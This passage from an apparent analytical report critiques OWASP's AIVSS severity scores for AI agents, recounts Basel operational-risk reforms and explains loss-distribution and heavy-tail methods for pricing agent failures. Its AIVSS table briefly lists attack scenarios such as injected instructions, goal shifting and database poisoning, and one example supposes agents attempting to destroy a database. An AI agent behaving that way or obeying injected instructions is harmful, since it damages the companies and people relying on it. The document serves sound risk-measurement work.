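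*Problems with Scoring Methods and Ordinal Scales in Risk Assessment* (Hubbard and Evans, 2010) reviewed the research on these errors and concluded that the benefit users see in scoring methods is probably illusory in most cases. A scorecard can make people more confident in a decision without improving it. The remedy is to compare scores with later outcomes, but most users have too little data to do this. Suppose a company has 20 systems graded Critical and 20 graded High, and one serious failure occurs, in a Critical system. Grades with no predictive value would produce that result half the time. Even five failures in five different years, all in Critical systems, would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

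### A scorecard for agents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, released version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) in March 2026. AIVSS rates security flaws in agents from 0 to 10. It starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have long used to rate the severity of flaws in ordinary software. OWASP reasons that an agent can make an ordinary flaw much more harmful. Someone who breaks into a passive reporting tool might read a database, while an agent with the same flaw could read it, interpret the contents and email them to a competitor.

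The formula adds an uplift to the CVSS base score and then adjusts for safeguards:

uplift = (10 − CVSS base) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum covers ten properties: autonomy, access to tools, control by natural language, awareness of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identities, work with other agents and self-modification. An assessor rates each one 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full). An agent scores 0 for autonomy if a human approves every action, 0.5 if it acts alone only in a test environment or on non-critical work, and 1 if it acts alone in live or critical systems.

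The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working attack exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that the organisation has validated. By default, the multiplier is 0.97 and the mitigation factor is 1.

In OWASP's first worked example, an attacker types malicious instructions into a public-facing agent that can generate and run code inside the company. The agent follows them and infects internal systems. The flaw's CVSS score is 9.4. The assessor rates eight of the ten factors 1, and rates memory and self-modification 0.5 each, for a factor sum of 9. The uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.52, so the final score is 9.92, which rounds to 9.9.

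OWASP works through nine more examples in the same way:

| Example | CVSS base | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions make an agent infect internal systems | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| One message sends a chain of agents into error | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Attacker takes over the agent that directs the others | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
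| Deepfake identity used to extort a chief executive | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Insider poisons a public relations agent's database | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| False data makes an agent shut off a city's water | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Compromised software library takes over the host | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Agents fail to log their actions | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

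AIVSS uses the same severity bands as CVSS: Critical from 9.0, High from 7.0, Medium from 4.0 and Low below that. By base score, three of these examples are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. After the uplift, seven are Critical and three are High.

The formula compresses the range of scores. The uplift equals a share of the gap between the base score and 10, and for an agent with a factor sum of 9, that share is 87% at the default multiplier. Two flaws in such an agent with base scores of 2 and 9 would therefore score 9.0 and 9.9, both Critical, and even the most trivial flaw would score at least 8.7. These scores may be a fair warning about the agent, but they give a security team very little help in deciding which flaws to fix first.

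Because the ten factors are added together, no single one can change the score much. A flaw with a base score of 5 scores 9.9 in an agent that has every property in full. Requiring a human to approve every action would lower the autonomy rating from 1 to 0, but the score would only fall to 9.4, which is still Critical. A sum also can't represent how the factors interact. OWASP describes agents' capabilities as "force multipliers", and in practice they do seem to multiply, since powerful tools are far more dangerous when nobody checks their use.

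The mitigation factor raises the opposite concern because strong safeguards multiply the score by 0.67, which limits any strongly protected system to a score of 6.7, or Medium. The takeover in the first example would drop from 9.9 to 6.6. The lower score might understate a rare disaster, or it might understate the effect of the safeguards, since a control that prevents 999 attacks in 1,000 would cut the expected loss by 99.9% but the score by only a third. OWASP describes 0.67 as a provisional value that its designers agreed on, and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their safeguards work.

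### Whether AIVSS follows its own rule

OWASP says that the step from 5 to 6 on its scale does not represent the same difference in harm or money as the step from 9 to 10, and it tells users, "Do not average scores across findings." It advises them to work with severity bands and treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent. A platform score like the one Palo Alto Networks computes would break the rule against averaging.

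OWASP's formula averages ten ratings, even though its own reporting template describes them as points on an ordinal scale. The rubric puts 0.5 halfway between 0 and 1, but it doesn't establish that partial autonomy carries half the risk of full autonomy.

Changing the middle value for two invented agents shows how much this matters. Both have the same flaw, with a base score of 6. The first has eight factors rated partial and two rated absent. The second is rated full on autonomy, tool access and the ability to modify itself, and absent on the other seven factors.

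| Value of "partial" | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.6 (High) | 7.2 (High) |
| 0.3 | 6.9 (Medium) | 7.2 (High) |

Both versions put none, partial and full in the same order, and an ordinal scale specifies only order. Yet the agents swap places in the ranking, and the first moves to a lower band. OWASP tells users that differences across a band boundary are meaningful, so the choice between 0.5 and 0.3 could determine which agent gets attention.

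The advice against averaging final scores is sound, and it also counts against summing the factors. OWASP could defend the sum by treating 0, 0.5 and 1 as points in an index, like decathlon points, rather than as measurements. Such points can be added without proof that they match reality, but the total then has no established connection to harm. The same defense would also permit averaging the final scores, since they too are set by definition.

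The ten worked examples show signs of the other faults. Opacity gets a 1 in all ten, so it raises every score without helping to distinguish between them. Natural language and context get matching ratings in nine of the ten, which suggests they may partly measure the same thing. Ten examples from one team are too few to prove this, but a user with a few hundred assessments could check it quickly.

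Assessors could also disagree about what they are rating. The rubric describes properties of the agent, but in its examples OWASP often rates how relevant a property is to the particular flaw. In the missing-logs example, it gives the natural language and context factors a 0 each because the cause is a coding defect. If the agent takes instructions in plain English and acts on broad information about its surroundings, an assessor who followed the rubric literally would give each factor a 1. That would raise the factor sum from 6.5 to 8.5 and the score from 8.3 to 9.2, moving the flaw from High to Critical.

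### Scores that rank and prompt action

Defenders of scorecards can fairly answer much of this criticism by saying that they use scores to decide what to fix first, not to measure risk. A team with 200 known flaws and time to fix 20 has to choose among them. OWASP presents AIVSS as a way to set priorities and decide which agents need closer review before release, and does not claim that it forecasts annual losses.

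The individual ratings may be more useful for this than the final score. When a small technical flaw receives a large uplift, as with the assistant whose goal an attacker shifts, OWASP advises limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the flaw. This advice is practical, and a team could reach it from the ten individual ratings without adding them up. To fill in the list, someone also has to find out which tools the agent has and who approves its actions. OWASP recommends repeating the exercise whenever an agent gains new tools or connections, so the rating can change before any loss occurs, which is one supporter's main argument for scorecards in banks.

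OWASP is also developing a companion method based on decision trees, in which an assessor would answer a series of questions to arrive at an action. Such a tree can work entirely with ordered categories, so it avoids the arithmetic, but two assessors could still answer the questions differently.

A ranking still has to put the worst problems near the top, and there is little evidence that it does. In December 2025 OWASP surveyed its contributors on the relative severity of its ten risk categories. They placed access control failures first, followed closely by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. In the worked examples, goal manipulation has the lowest score. Cascading failures ranked near the bottom of the survey, but their example is rated Critical. Neither list confirms the other, though they don't strictly conflict, because contributors judged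 whole categories and each example covers one scenario.

The contributors' average ratings for the ten risks also spanned only 31% of the available range. OWASP interprets this as a sign that the risks are closely connected, but disagreement among the contributors would produce the same pattern. If half of them ranked a risk first and half ranked it tenth, its average would be in the middle, just as if they had all ranked it there.

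The defence is weaker for catastrophes. Neither a Critical grade nor an action score estimates loss, and the scale stops at 10 however bad the outcome. A company can reasonably use the grade to decide that an agent needs a second approver, but not to decide how much insurance to buy.

### How the Basel Committee gave up on banks' own models

The Basel Committee also withdrew the loss models that Basel II allowed beside scorecards, after trying them for a decade, so the faults of scorecards don't necessarily favour loss models. ORX's *Basel III and standardised approaches to capital* (2023) reports that the committee proposed one standardised method in March 2016 to replace every existing approach, including the AMA, and confirmed the change in December 2017. The pandemic then delayed the start.

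The AMA let banks combine four kinds of input in any proportion they saw fit. *Weighing criticism of the SMA reveals a lack of balance*, a 2016 article from the trade publication Risk.net, lists these as a bank's own losses, other banks' losses, imagined scenarios, and factors describing the business and its controls. The committee had hoped that good practice would emerge from the variety of approaches, but it concluded that its expectations "failed to materialise". It objected to the complexity of the models and to the range of modelling choices, which made it hard to compare banks' capital. Estimates of a once-in-a-thousand-years loss are also very unstable, so two reasonable models could give very different answers.

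The replacement is a formula that anyone can check. As the Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for operational risk* explains, it begins with the business indicator, a measure of a bank's size drawn from its financial statements. Multiplying the indicator by fixed percentages, which rise with size, gives the business indicator component. An internal loss multiplier then adjusts this for the bank's own history:

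capital = business indicator component × internal loss multiplier

multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (15 × average annual loss / component)^0.8)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, e is about 2.718, and the average covers ten years. For a bank with an indicator of €2 billion, the component is 12% of the first billion plus 15% of the second, or €270 million. If the bank has lost an average of €18 million a year, 15 times that is also €270 million, so the multiplier is 1 and the capital is €270 million. If its losses double, the multiplier rises to 1.24 and the capital to €335 million. The logarithm dampens the effect of high losses, so a bank with one very bad decade doesn't face a ruinous charge.

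An equivalent for agents would base the money set aside on the number and value of the transactions they handle, with some adjustment for past incidents. It would not use action scores.

Bankers reacted angrily to the 2016 proposal. *Discarding the AMA could become a source of op risk*, also from Risk.net, called the reforms "ill-conceived" and reported practitioners' complaint that the evidence did not support the changes. *Weighing criticism of the SMA* set out the main objections. A formula based on past losses could penalise a bank for mistakes in a business it had already sold, and it could let a bank with a clean record expand into dangerous areas at little cost. Banks might also be tempted to record operational losses as credit losses to keep their history clean. The article concluded that the committee had sacrificed too much risk sensitivity for simplicity.

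Others doubted that the loss history belonged in the formula. *Does Basel's op risk internal loss multiplier add up?* quotes Travis Hill, then vice-chair of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, who suspected that a 2023 American version of the rules "overstates our ability to understand and predict operational risk". But the economists Curti and Migueis found in a 2023 Federal Reserve paper that past losses help to predict future ones, even after allowing for a wide range of financial characteristics (cited in the Risk Accounting Standards Board's 2026 comments on the latest US proposal). They suggest that the losses reflect things that are otherwise hard to measure, such as the quality of controls and a bank's appetite for risk, which scorecards try to capture through questions.

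National authorities may set the multiplier to 1, which removes loss history from the calculation. *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing the CRR* (Lovegrove, Born and Vester, 2026) reports that the business indicator component has replaced all the earlier approaches in the European Union. Two EU banks of the same size and business mix therefore face the same requirement, regardless of their past losses.

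The United States has taken longer. Its regulators proposed new rules in 2023, but Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) recounts how opposition from Congress, the industry and some Federal Reserve governors defeated them. In March 2026 the regulators withdrew that plan and proposed another, under which the largest banks would stop using internal estimates for operational risk. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) describes a capital requirement that would be in line with business volume, with adjustments for activities such as investment management where regulators have observed lower operational risk.

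Size is a rough substitute for risk, and the way the proposal measures size is already in dispute. Mayer Brown objects that banks could not subtract credit card fee expenses from credit card fee income when calculating their exposure, although the proposal allows similar subtractions in other businesses. A bank that takes in $10 billion in card fees and pays out $9 billion would look much larger than one that takes in $2 billion and pays out $1 billion, even though both keep $1 billion.

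The proposal had no deadline for putting the rules into effect (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). On 1 December 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*).

The same proposal keeps banks' own models for market risk, the risk of losses from changing prices, but has them use expected shortfall instead of VaR. Markets produce new prices every day, which gives modellers a large record to test against. Ruinous operational losses are much rarer, and the regulators have chosen a formula based mainly on bank size for them.

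## Combining how often losses occur with how large they are

In the loss distribution approach, a modeller divides losses into groups, chooses one distribution for the number of losses in each group and another for their size, and then combines the two. The result is a range of possible yearly totals with a probability for each, which a sum of action scores cannot provide. Most of the internal models once allowed under the Basel Committee's capital rules for operational risk used this approach. The Committee has since dropped those models from its rules, but the approach is still in use. *Pricing the DeFi Tail* (2026), for example, applies it to decentralised finance (financial services that run as programs on a blockchain).

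### Dividing losses into cells

A cell is a group of losses similar enough to share one model. Basel II gave banks a grid of eight business lines by seven types of event, or 56 cells. Shevchenko notes that banks could use their own divisions if they could map their losses back to the grid. A company that deploys AI agents might divide its losses by task and kind of failure, so mistaken refunds and deleted files would fall into different cells.

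Narrow cells contain similar losses, but few of them. In decentralised finance, no protocol (a program that holds customers' money) had suffered enough losses to model alone, so the study pooled losses by sector even though protocols differ greatly in size. Banks never agreed on how finely to divide their losses. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009), a survey of 42 banks, suggests that their choices may have depended as much on modellers' preferences as on real differences in risk.

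The invented fleet of agents takes 10 million actions a year, and its losses fall into only three cells: slips, moderate failures and severe failures. All losses within a cell are the same size, which is unrealistic but makes the arithmetic easy to check.

### How many losses

The usual starting point is the Poisson distribution. If losses occur independently at a steady average rate of λ a year, the probability of exactly k losses is

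P(N = k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

where k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1. For the fleet, λ is 10,000 for slips, 10 for moderate failures and 0.01 for severe ones. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the number of moderate failures has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2.

Failures often cluster. One faulty update might cause a dozen in a week, followed by months without any. The negative binomial distribution allows for this by letting the underlying rate vary. Its variance is μ + μ²/r, where μ is the mean and a smaller r means more clustering. With r = 2, the fleet still averages 10 moderate failures a year, but the standard deviation rises to 7.7, and the chance of 20 or more failures in a year rises from about 1 in 290 to 1 in 9. *Pricing the DeFi Tail* uses the negative binomial for monthly counts, while the banks in the 2009 survey commonly used the Poisson.

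### How large each loss is

A severity distribution gives the probability that a loss, once it occurs, exceeds any given amount. The banks agreed much less about which severity distribution to use. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae, 2010) lists nine candidates, from the exponential, which makes very large losses extremely unlikely, to the Pareto, which makes them far more common. Shevchenko says the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, is popular because it is easy to fit. A modeller can also use recorded losses up to some threshold and a fitted curve above it.

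The standard model assumes that each loss is an independent draw from the same severity distribution, and that the number of losses in a year is independent of their size.

### The mean and variance of the total

The year's total for one cell is L = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N. Its mean and variance follow directly from those of the count N and the individual loss X:

E[L] = E[N] × E[X]

Var[L] = E[N] × Var[X] + Var[N] × (E[X])²

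The first term of the variance comes from uncertainty about the size of each loss, and the second from uncertainty about how many there will be. With a Poisson count, E[N] and Var[N] both equal λ, so the variance becomes λ × (Var[X] + (E[X])²), which simplifies to

Var[L] = λ × E[X²]

Squaring gives large losses enormous weight. If the cells are independent, their variances add up:

| Failure | λ | Cost of each | Mean yearly loss | Variance (dollars squared) |
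|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 10,000 | $50 | $0.5 million | 25 million |
| Moderate | 10 | $20,000 | $0.2 million | 4 billion |
| Severe | 0.01 | $100 million | $1 million | 100 trillion |

Only about one failure in a million is severe, but severe failures account for 59% of the expected loss and 99.996% of the variance. The standard deviation of the total yearly loss is $10 million, almost six times the mean.

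The fleet's 99% VaR is $0.99 million and its 99.9% VaR is $100.8 million. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would give $25 million and $33 million, which is far too high at the 99% level and far too low at the 99.9% level.

Approximating the total loss with a normal distribution also fails when individual losses vary smoothly in size. Shevchenko (2010), in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions*, gives an example with an average of 100 lognormal losses a year. A normal distribution with the correct mean and variance gives a 99.9% VaR of about 2,430, while the accurate figure is 5,853.

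### Simulating the year

There is rarely a simple formula for the whole distribution of L. The easiest way to calculate it is Monte Carlo simulation, which generates a large number of imaginary years at random. For several independent cells, the steps are:

1. Choose K, the number of years to simulate. Shevchenko suggests at least 100,000 for a 99.9% VaR.
2. For each cell, draw a number of losses N from its frequency distribution.
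3. Draw N separate amounts from that cell's severity distribution and add them up. If N is 0, the cell's total is 0.
4. Add the cell totals together and store the result as one year's L.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh random numbers until there are K yearly totals.
6. Sort the totals from smallest to largest. Their average is the expected loss. VaR at level q is the total at position Kq + 1, after rounding Kq down to a whole number. Expected shortfall is the average of that total and all the larger ones.

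For the fleet, step 3 only requires multiplying N by the fixed cost. With 100,000 simulated years, the 99% VaR is the total at position 99,001 and the 99.9% VaR is the total at position 99,901.

### The fleet's distribution

The fleet's losses are simple enough to calculate without simulation. The chance of a year with no severe failure is e^(−0.01), or 99.005%. Such a year costs about $0.7 million, give or take $63,000. The chance of exactly one severe failure is 0.990%, and the chance of two or more is 0.005%.

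| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Median year | $0.70 million |
| Expected loss | $1.7 million |
| 99% VaR | $0.99 million |
| 99.9% VaR | $100.8 million |
| 99% expected shortfall | $100.7 million |

The expected loss is higher than the 99% VaR because it includes the rare years with a $100 million loss, while the 99% VaR falls just short of them. Those years make up 0.995% of all years, slightly less than the worst 1% that the 99% VaR leaves out.

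A small increase in risk can therefore raise the VaR sharply. If the fleet took 1% more actions, the chance of a severe failure would rise to 1.005% and the 99% VaR would jump from $0.99 million to more than $100 million, while the 99% expected shortfall would rise by only about 0.5%. Clustering also changes the VaR far more than the expected shortfall. If moderate failures follow the negative binomial distribution described above, the 99% VaR rises to $1.85 million, but the expected shortfall barely changes.

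Adding separate VaRs also understates the fleet's combined risk. The 99% VaR is $0.51 million for slips, $0.36 million for moderate failures and zero for severe failures, because more than 99% of years have none. These add up to $0.87 million, less than the $0.99 million for the whole fleet.

Estimating the 99% VaR by simulation makes the instability worse. A simulation of 100,000 years has an average of 995 years with a severe failure, with a standard deviation of 31. The 99% VaR is the 99,001st annual total, counting up from the smallest. If at least 1,000 years have a severe failure, that total comes from one of them, and the VaR is more than $100 million. This happens in about 44% of simulations.

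Shevchenko provides a check for this kind of error. The true VaR has a 95% chance of lying between the totals at positions Kq − 1.96√(Kq(1 − q)) and Kq + 1.96√(Kq(1 − q)), which are 98,938 and 99,062 here after rounding outwards. In most simulations of the fleet, the first of these totals would be under $1 million and the second over $100 million, so the check would show that the estimate is unreliable. The expected shortfall varies by only a few percent between simulations, whereas Shevchenko finds that it typically has a larger error than VaR when losses are heavy-tailed. The fleet differs because its severe losses all cost the same.

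### Panjer recursion and Fourier methods

Two other methods calculate the distribution without random numbers. Both start by rounding losses to multiples of a fixed unit, such as $1,000.

Panjer recursion works out the probability of each yearly total from the probabilities of all the smaller totals. Let f_j be the probability that a single loss is j units, and h_n the probability that the year's total is n units. With a Poisson count, and if no loss rounds to zero,

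h₀ = e^(−λ)

h_n = (λ/n) × (1 × f₁ × h_(n−1) + 2 × f₂ × h_(n−2) + … + n × f_n × h₀)

A program can start at h₀ and continue until the probabilities add up to 99.9%, at which point n is the VaR in units.

Fourier methods convert the severity distribution into a combination of waves. In this form, adding independent losses becomes multiplication, so a short formula can account for every possible number of losses. Converting the result back gives the distribution of total losses. The main danger is that totals too large for the calculation wrap around and are counted as small ones. A technique called tilting reduces this error by shrinking the tail before the conversion and restoring it afterwards.

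Shevchenko timed the methods on an ordinary laptop, calculating the 99.9% VaR for lognormal losses:

| Average losses a year | Monte Carlo | Panjer | Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9 minutes | 8.5 seconds | 0.19 seconds |
| 1,000 | 11.7 minutes | 3.6 hours | 7.9 seconds |

The Panjer and Fourier results were accurate to five digits, while the Monte Carlo results still had standard errors of 0.5% and 0.9%. Computers are faster now, but the comparison is still useful. Panjer recursion is easy to program and works well for moderate counts, while Fourier methods are better for large ones. Monte Carlo is slow but, unlike the other two methods, easily handles cells whose losses depend on each other.

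A simple Panjer program would fail on the fleet's slips because its starting value, e^(−10,000), is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, which can only handle λ up to about 700. The solution is to calculate the distribution for a sixteenth of the slips (λ = 625) and then combine the result with itself four times, doubling the number of slips each time.

### What an action log must record

To use this method for agents, a company needs the number of loss events, the size of each in a common unit, and the exposure, which is the number of opportunities for a loss. Ten mistaken refunds in a year is an error rate of 1% if the agents issued 1,000 refunds, but one in a million if they issued 10 million. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI, multiplies severity by probability by usage, and recommends that insurers get usage directly from software records, such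 as the number of calls to a model.

The amount at stake also limits the size of a loss. *Pricing the DeFi Tail* caps each simulated loss at the largest sum exposed in any one protocol in the sector. Similarly, an agent whose payment tool rejects transfers above $10,000 can't lose more than that in a single transfer, though it could make many.

Banks had to record the date of each loss, the gross amount, any money recovered and a description of the cause. The 2009 survey found that they still measured similar events differently, partly because the rules did not define a gross loss or a recovery. If an agent sends out $20,000 in mistaken refunds and the company recovers $15,000, the loss could be recorded as $20,000 gross or $5,000 net. Either figure can be useful, but a severity distribution isn't useful if it mixes them.

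A good log also includes failures that did no harm. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, splits expected loss per exposure into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm

The middle factor covers the safeguards. Suppose the fleet's agents try to destroy the main database once in a million actions, and safeguards stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts. The database would then be destroyed once in a billion actions, which is too rare to measure from losses. But the company would see about ten attempts a year, and it could test the safeguards thousands of times on a copy of the system. The less closely those tests resembled real failures, the less reliable the estimate would be.

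Anthropic's study of nearly a million tool calls includes a count of actions and a rating for each, but no record of losses. For example, Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place. It also sampled individual calls, so deployments that use many calls per task were overrepresented.

A company could convert ratings from 1 to 10 into frequencies by checking how often actions with each rating fail. If 200,000 actions rated 7 led to four failures, their failure rate would be about 1 in 50,000. The company would still need to know how large the loss from each failure is, and actions with the same rating can cause very different losses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai, et al., 2026) points out that a write to a database might be harmless for one customer and catastrophic for another.

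For each episode, Xu and colleagues store the customer's profile, the type of task, the value of the exposed assets, the probability of a loss and its likely size. A fitted curve converts a score for the agent's behaviour into the probability of a loss. The score ranked 5,000 recorded coding runs by danger only moderately well, with a result of 0.637 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

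Xu and colleagues tested insurance pricing on a simulated portfolio. Charging every customer the same price gave an average error of $17,700 per episode, and taking the customer and the agent's behaviour into account reduced it to $569. But the losses used to measure this error came from rules the researchers wrote, with dollar amounts based on 31 public cases because insurers did not yet have a history of settled claims for agents. The result supports recording the customer and the assets at stake, but it doesn't establish that the prices would cover real losses.

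### Where the method breaks

The Poisson model assumes a stable rate, but agents' failure rates can change overnight. Suppose an update makes the fleet's severe failures ten times as likely for one month, until someone reverses it. The chance of a severe failure that year rises from 1.0% to 1.7%, and the expected loss rises from $1.7 million to about $2.5 million. The chance of a severe failure during that month is only 0.8%, so the loss record would almost certainly show nothing unusual. Attackers who adapt to the defences make rates even less stable.

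Frequency and severity may also rise together. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer sessions in which an agent took 12 consequential steps, and an attack occurred in 3% of the sessions. In their example for financial harm, an attack raised the chance of a harmful action at each step from 0.4% to 18%. It also cut the recoverable share of the damage from 85% to 25% and made the damage spread 2.5 times as far. Multiplying the average probability, severity and reach gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true average was $1,775. Attacked sessions made up 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. The inputs were illustrative, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about real agents, but multiplying averages will underestimate losses whenever the same cause makes failures both more common and more severe.

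The fleet calculation also treats failures as independent, both within and between cells. If many agents run on the same model, one fault could make them all fail together, and bad years would be more common than calculated.

A modeller can still use the method for harms with no agreed monetary value by measuring them in other units, such as hours of outage or the number of people affected, and calculating a separate distribution for each unit. For harms that people can only rank, such as damage to a company's reputation, Srivastava recommends estimating the probability of reaching a stated level instead of turning the levels into numbers and averaging them. A company might then report a 1% chance of losing more than $1 million in the coming year, a 2% chance of exposing the records of more than 1,000 people and a 0.5% chance of a regulator suspending its service.

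## Heavy tails and losses dominated by one event

Every severe failure in the invented fleet cost exactly $100 million, which made its bad years easy to calculate. Real failures vary in cost, and a company whose worst agent error so far cost $50,000 could face one next year that costs $5 million or $5 billion. How much it should worry depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they become larger.

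### Power laws and the tail index

A severity distribution has a heavy tail if very large losses are common enough to dominate the total. The standard model for such losses is the power law, which Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, define as

P(X > x) = L(x) / x^α

where α (alpha) is the tail index and L(x) changes so slowly that doubling a very large x leaves it almost the same. The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution, in which no loss is smaller than some minimum θ:

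P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α for any x of at least θ

A lower tail index α means a heavier tail. If α is 2, losses above $1 million are a hundredth as common as losses above $100,000. If α is 1, they are a tenth as common, and if α is 0.8, they are about a sixth as common.

When α is 1 or below, the average loss is infinite. Suppose α is 1 and the minimum loss is $10,000. Losses between $10,000 and $100,000 contribute about $23,000 to the average. Losses between $100,000 and $1 million are a tenth as common but ten times as large, so they contribute another $23,000, as does each tenfold band above them, without end. If α is above 1, each band contributes less than the one before it and the average is finite. The variance is infinite for any α up to 2.

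### One large loss or several smaller ones

Power laws belong to a wider class called subexponential distributions, whose tails fall more slowly than any exponential curve. The class also includes the lognormal, which always has a finite mean and variance. Böcker and Klüppelberg define it by comparing the sum of n independent losses with the largest of them. As x grows,

P(X₁ + X₂ + … + X_n > x) / P(largest of X₁ to X_n > x) → 1

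So when the total is extremely large, the largest loss is nearly always big enough to explain it.

Suppose a company suffers two independent Pareto losses, each with an α of 1 and a minimum of $10,000. Their total would exceed $10 million if at least one loss exceeded $10 million, which has about a 1 in 500 chance, or if both exceeded $5 million, which has a 1 in 250,000 chance. By contrast, if two exponential losses add up to $10 million, every split is equally likely, from $5 million each to nearly everything in one.

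A company with heavy-tailed losses therefore has to prevent or limit single large losses to avoid a ruinous year, and halving the cost of its small errors would barely reduce the risk of one.

### The single-loss approximation

Böcker and Klüppelberg use this property to estimate VaR without a simulation. They keep the standard assumptions of the loss distribution approach and add that the severity distribution is subexponential. The number of losses averages λ a year. The argument has four steps:

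1. For n losses and a very large x, the chance that the total exceeds x is close to the chance that the largest loss does.
2. That chance is close to n × P(X > x), because two losses above x in the same year would be extremely rare.
3. Averaging over the possible numbers of losses replaces n with λ, so the chance that the year's total exceeds x is about λ × P(X > x). This works for both Poisson and negative binomial counts.
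4. The total exceeds the VaR at level q with probability 1 − q. Setting λ × P(X > x) equal to 1 − q gives P(X > x) = (1 − q)/λ.

The result is

VaR at level q ≈ the severity quantile at 1 − (1 − q)/λ

With ten losses a year, the 99.9% VaR is the amount that only one loss in 10,000 exceeds. For Pareto losses the formula becomes

VaR ≈ θ × (λ / (1 − q))^(1/α)

The table applies it to a minimum loss of $10,000, ten losses a year and three values of the tail index.

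| Tail index | Median loss | One loss in ten exceeds | Average loss | 99.9% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $14,100 | $31,600 | $20,000 | $1 million |
| 1 | $20,000 | $100,000 | Infinite | $100 million |
| 0.8 | $23,800 | $178,000 | Infinite | $1 billion |

From the first row to the last, the median rises by less than $10,000 while the VaR rises a thousandfold, so knowing the typical loss is almost no help in estimating the worst one.

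Knowing the largest loss of a typical year doesn't help much either. In the middle row, the most likely size for the year's largest loss is $50,000, and the 99.9% VaR is 2,000 times that. Böcker and Klüppelberg calculate that this factor would be 524 for a tail index of 1.2 and 15,496 for 0.8. They suggest that an experienced manager could estimate the largest loss and multiply it by the right factor, but choosing the factor requires knowing the tail index.

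If a deployment grows and the number of losses rises tenfold, the formula implies that the 99.9% VaR roughly triples with a tail index of 2, rises tenfold with an index of 1, and almost 18-fold with an index of 0.8. Clustering has almost no effect at very high confidence levels, because only the average number of losses appears in the formula.

### Limits and the mean correction

The approximation is accurate only far out in the tail. With a tail index of 2, it puts the median total annual loss at $45,000. But a typical year has ten losses of at least $10,000 each, so the true median must be above $100,000.

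Even at high levels, the formula leaves out everything except the largest loss. A common correction adds the average cost of the others:

VaR at level q ≈ the severity quantile at 1 − (1 − q)/λ, plus λ × E[X]

With a tail index of 2, the average loss is $20,000, so ten other losses add $200,000 and raise the estimate from $1 million to $1.2 million. The correction includes ten other losses rather than nine because, when the number of losses follows a Poisson distribution, one huge loss doesn't change the expected number of other losses.

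In Shevchenko's example of 100 lognormal losses a year, the basic formula gives a 99.9% VaR of about 5,060 and the corrected one about 5,800, compared with an accurate figure of 5,853. In *The Calculation of Minimum Regulatory Capital using Single-Loss Approximations*, Degen warns against naive use of the basic formula and derives an improved version, which supports what earlier researchers had found mainly by experiment.

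If the tail index is 1 or below, the average loss is infinite, so the correction is unusable. Böcker and Klüppelberg confirmed by simulation that the basic formula is most accurate for very heavy tails. For such tails, however, a small error in the tail index produces a very large error in the VaR.

### Tail estimates from banks

In European Central Bank figures for Austrian banks, the 2,941 losses in trading and sales have a median of €4,000, a mean of €119,000 and a maximum of €100 million. The largest loss accounts for about 29% of the total.

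*The modelling of operational risk* (Moscadelli, 2004) analyses more than 47,000 losses from 89 banks, grouped into eight business lines. It uses the peaks-over-threshold method, which fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold. Chen and Wang report that the tail indices ranged from 0.7 to 1.2 and that six of the eight were below 1, which implies an infinite mean. Only two were significantly below 1 at the 95% confidence level, so the data don't rule out a finite mean for the other lines. Böcker and Klüppelberg give a wider range for the same study, roughly 0.7 to 1.7. Both ranges are below 2, so the variance is infinite in every business line.

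Chen and Wang also cite studies that estimate the tail index of cyber losses at between 0.6 and 0.7. Cyber losses may be a better guide to agent losses than most bank losses are, since attackers can cause both cyber losses and agent failures through software. With a tail index of 0.65, the 99.9% VaR in the Pareto example would be about $14 billion.

In *A Tale of Tails*, Dutta and Perry (2006) compared several models on loss records from seven US banks. For more than half of the banks, peaks over threshold gave an infinite mean whichever threshold they chose. When they fitted the curve to the largest 5% of losses, the capital needed to cover losses in 99.9% of years exceeded total assets at three of the banks. A version of the single-loss formula gave almost the same results.

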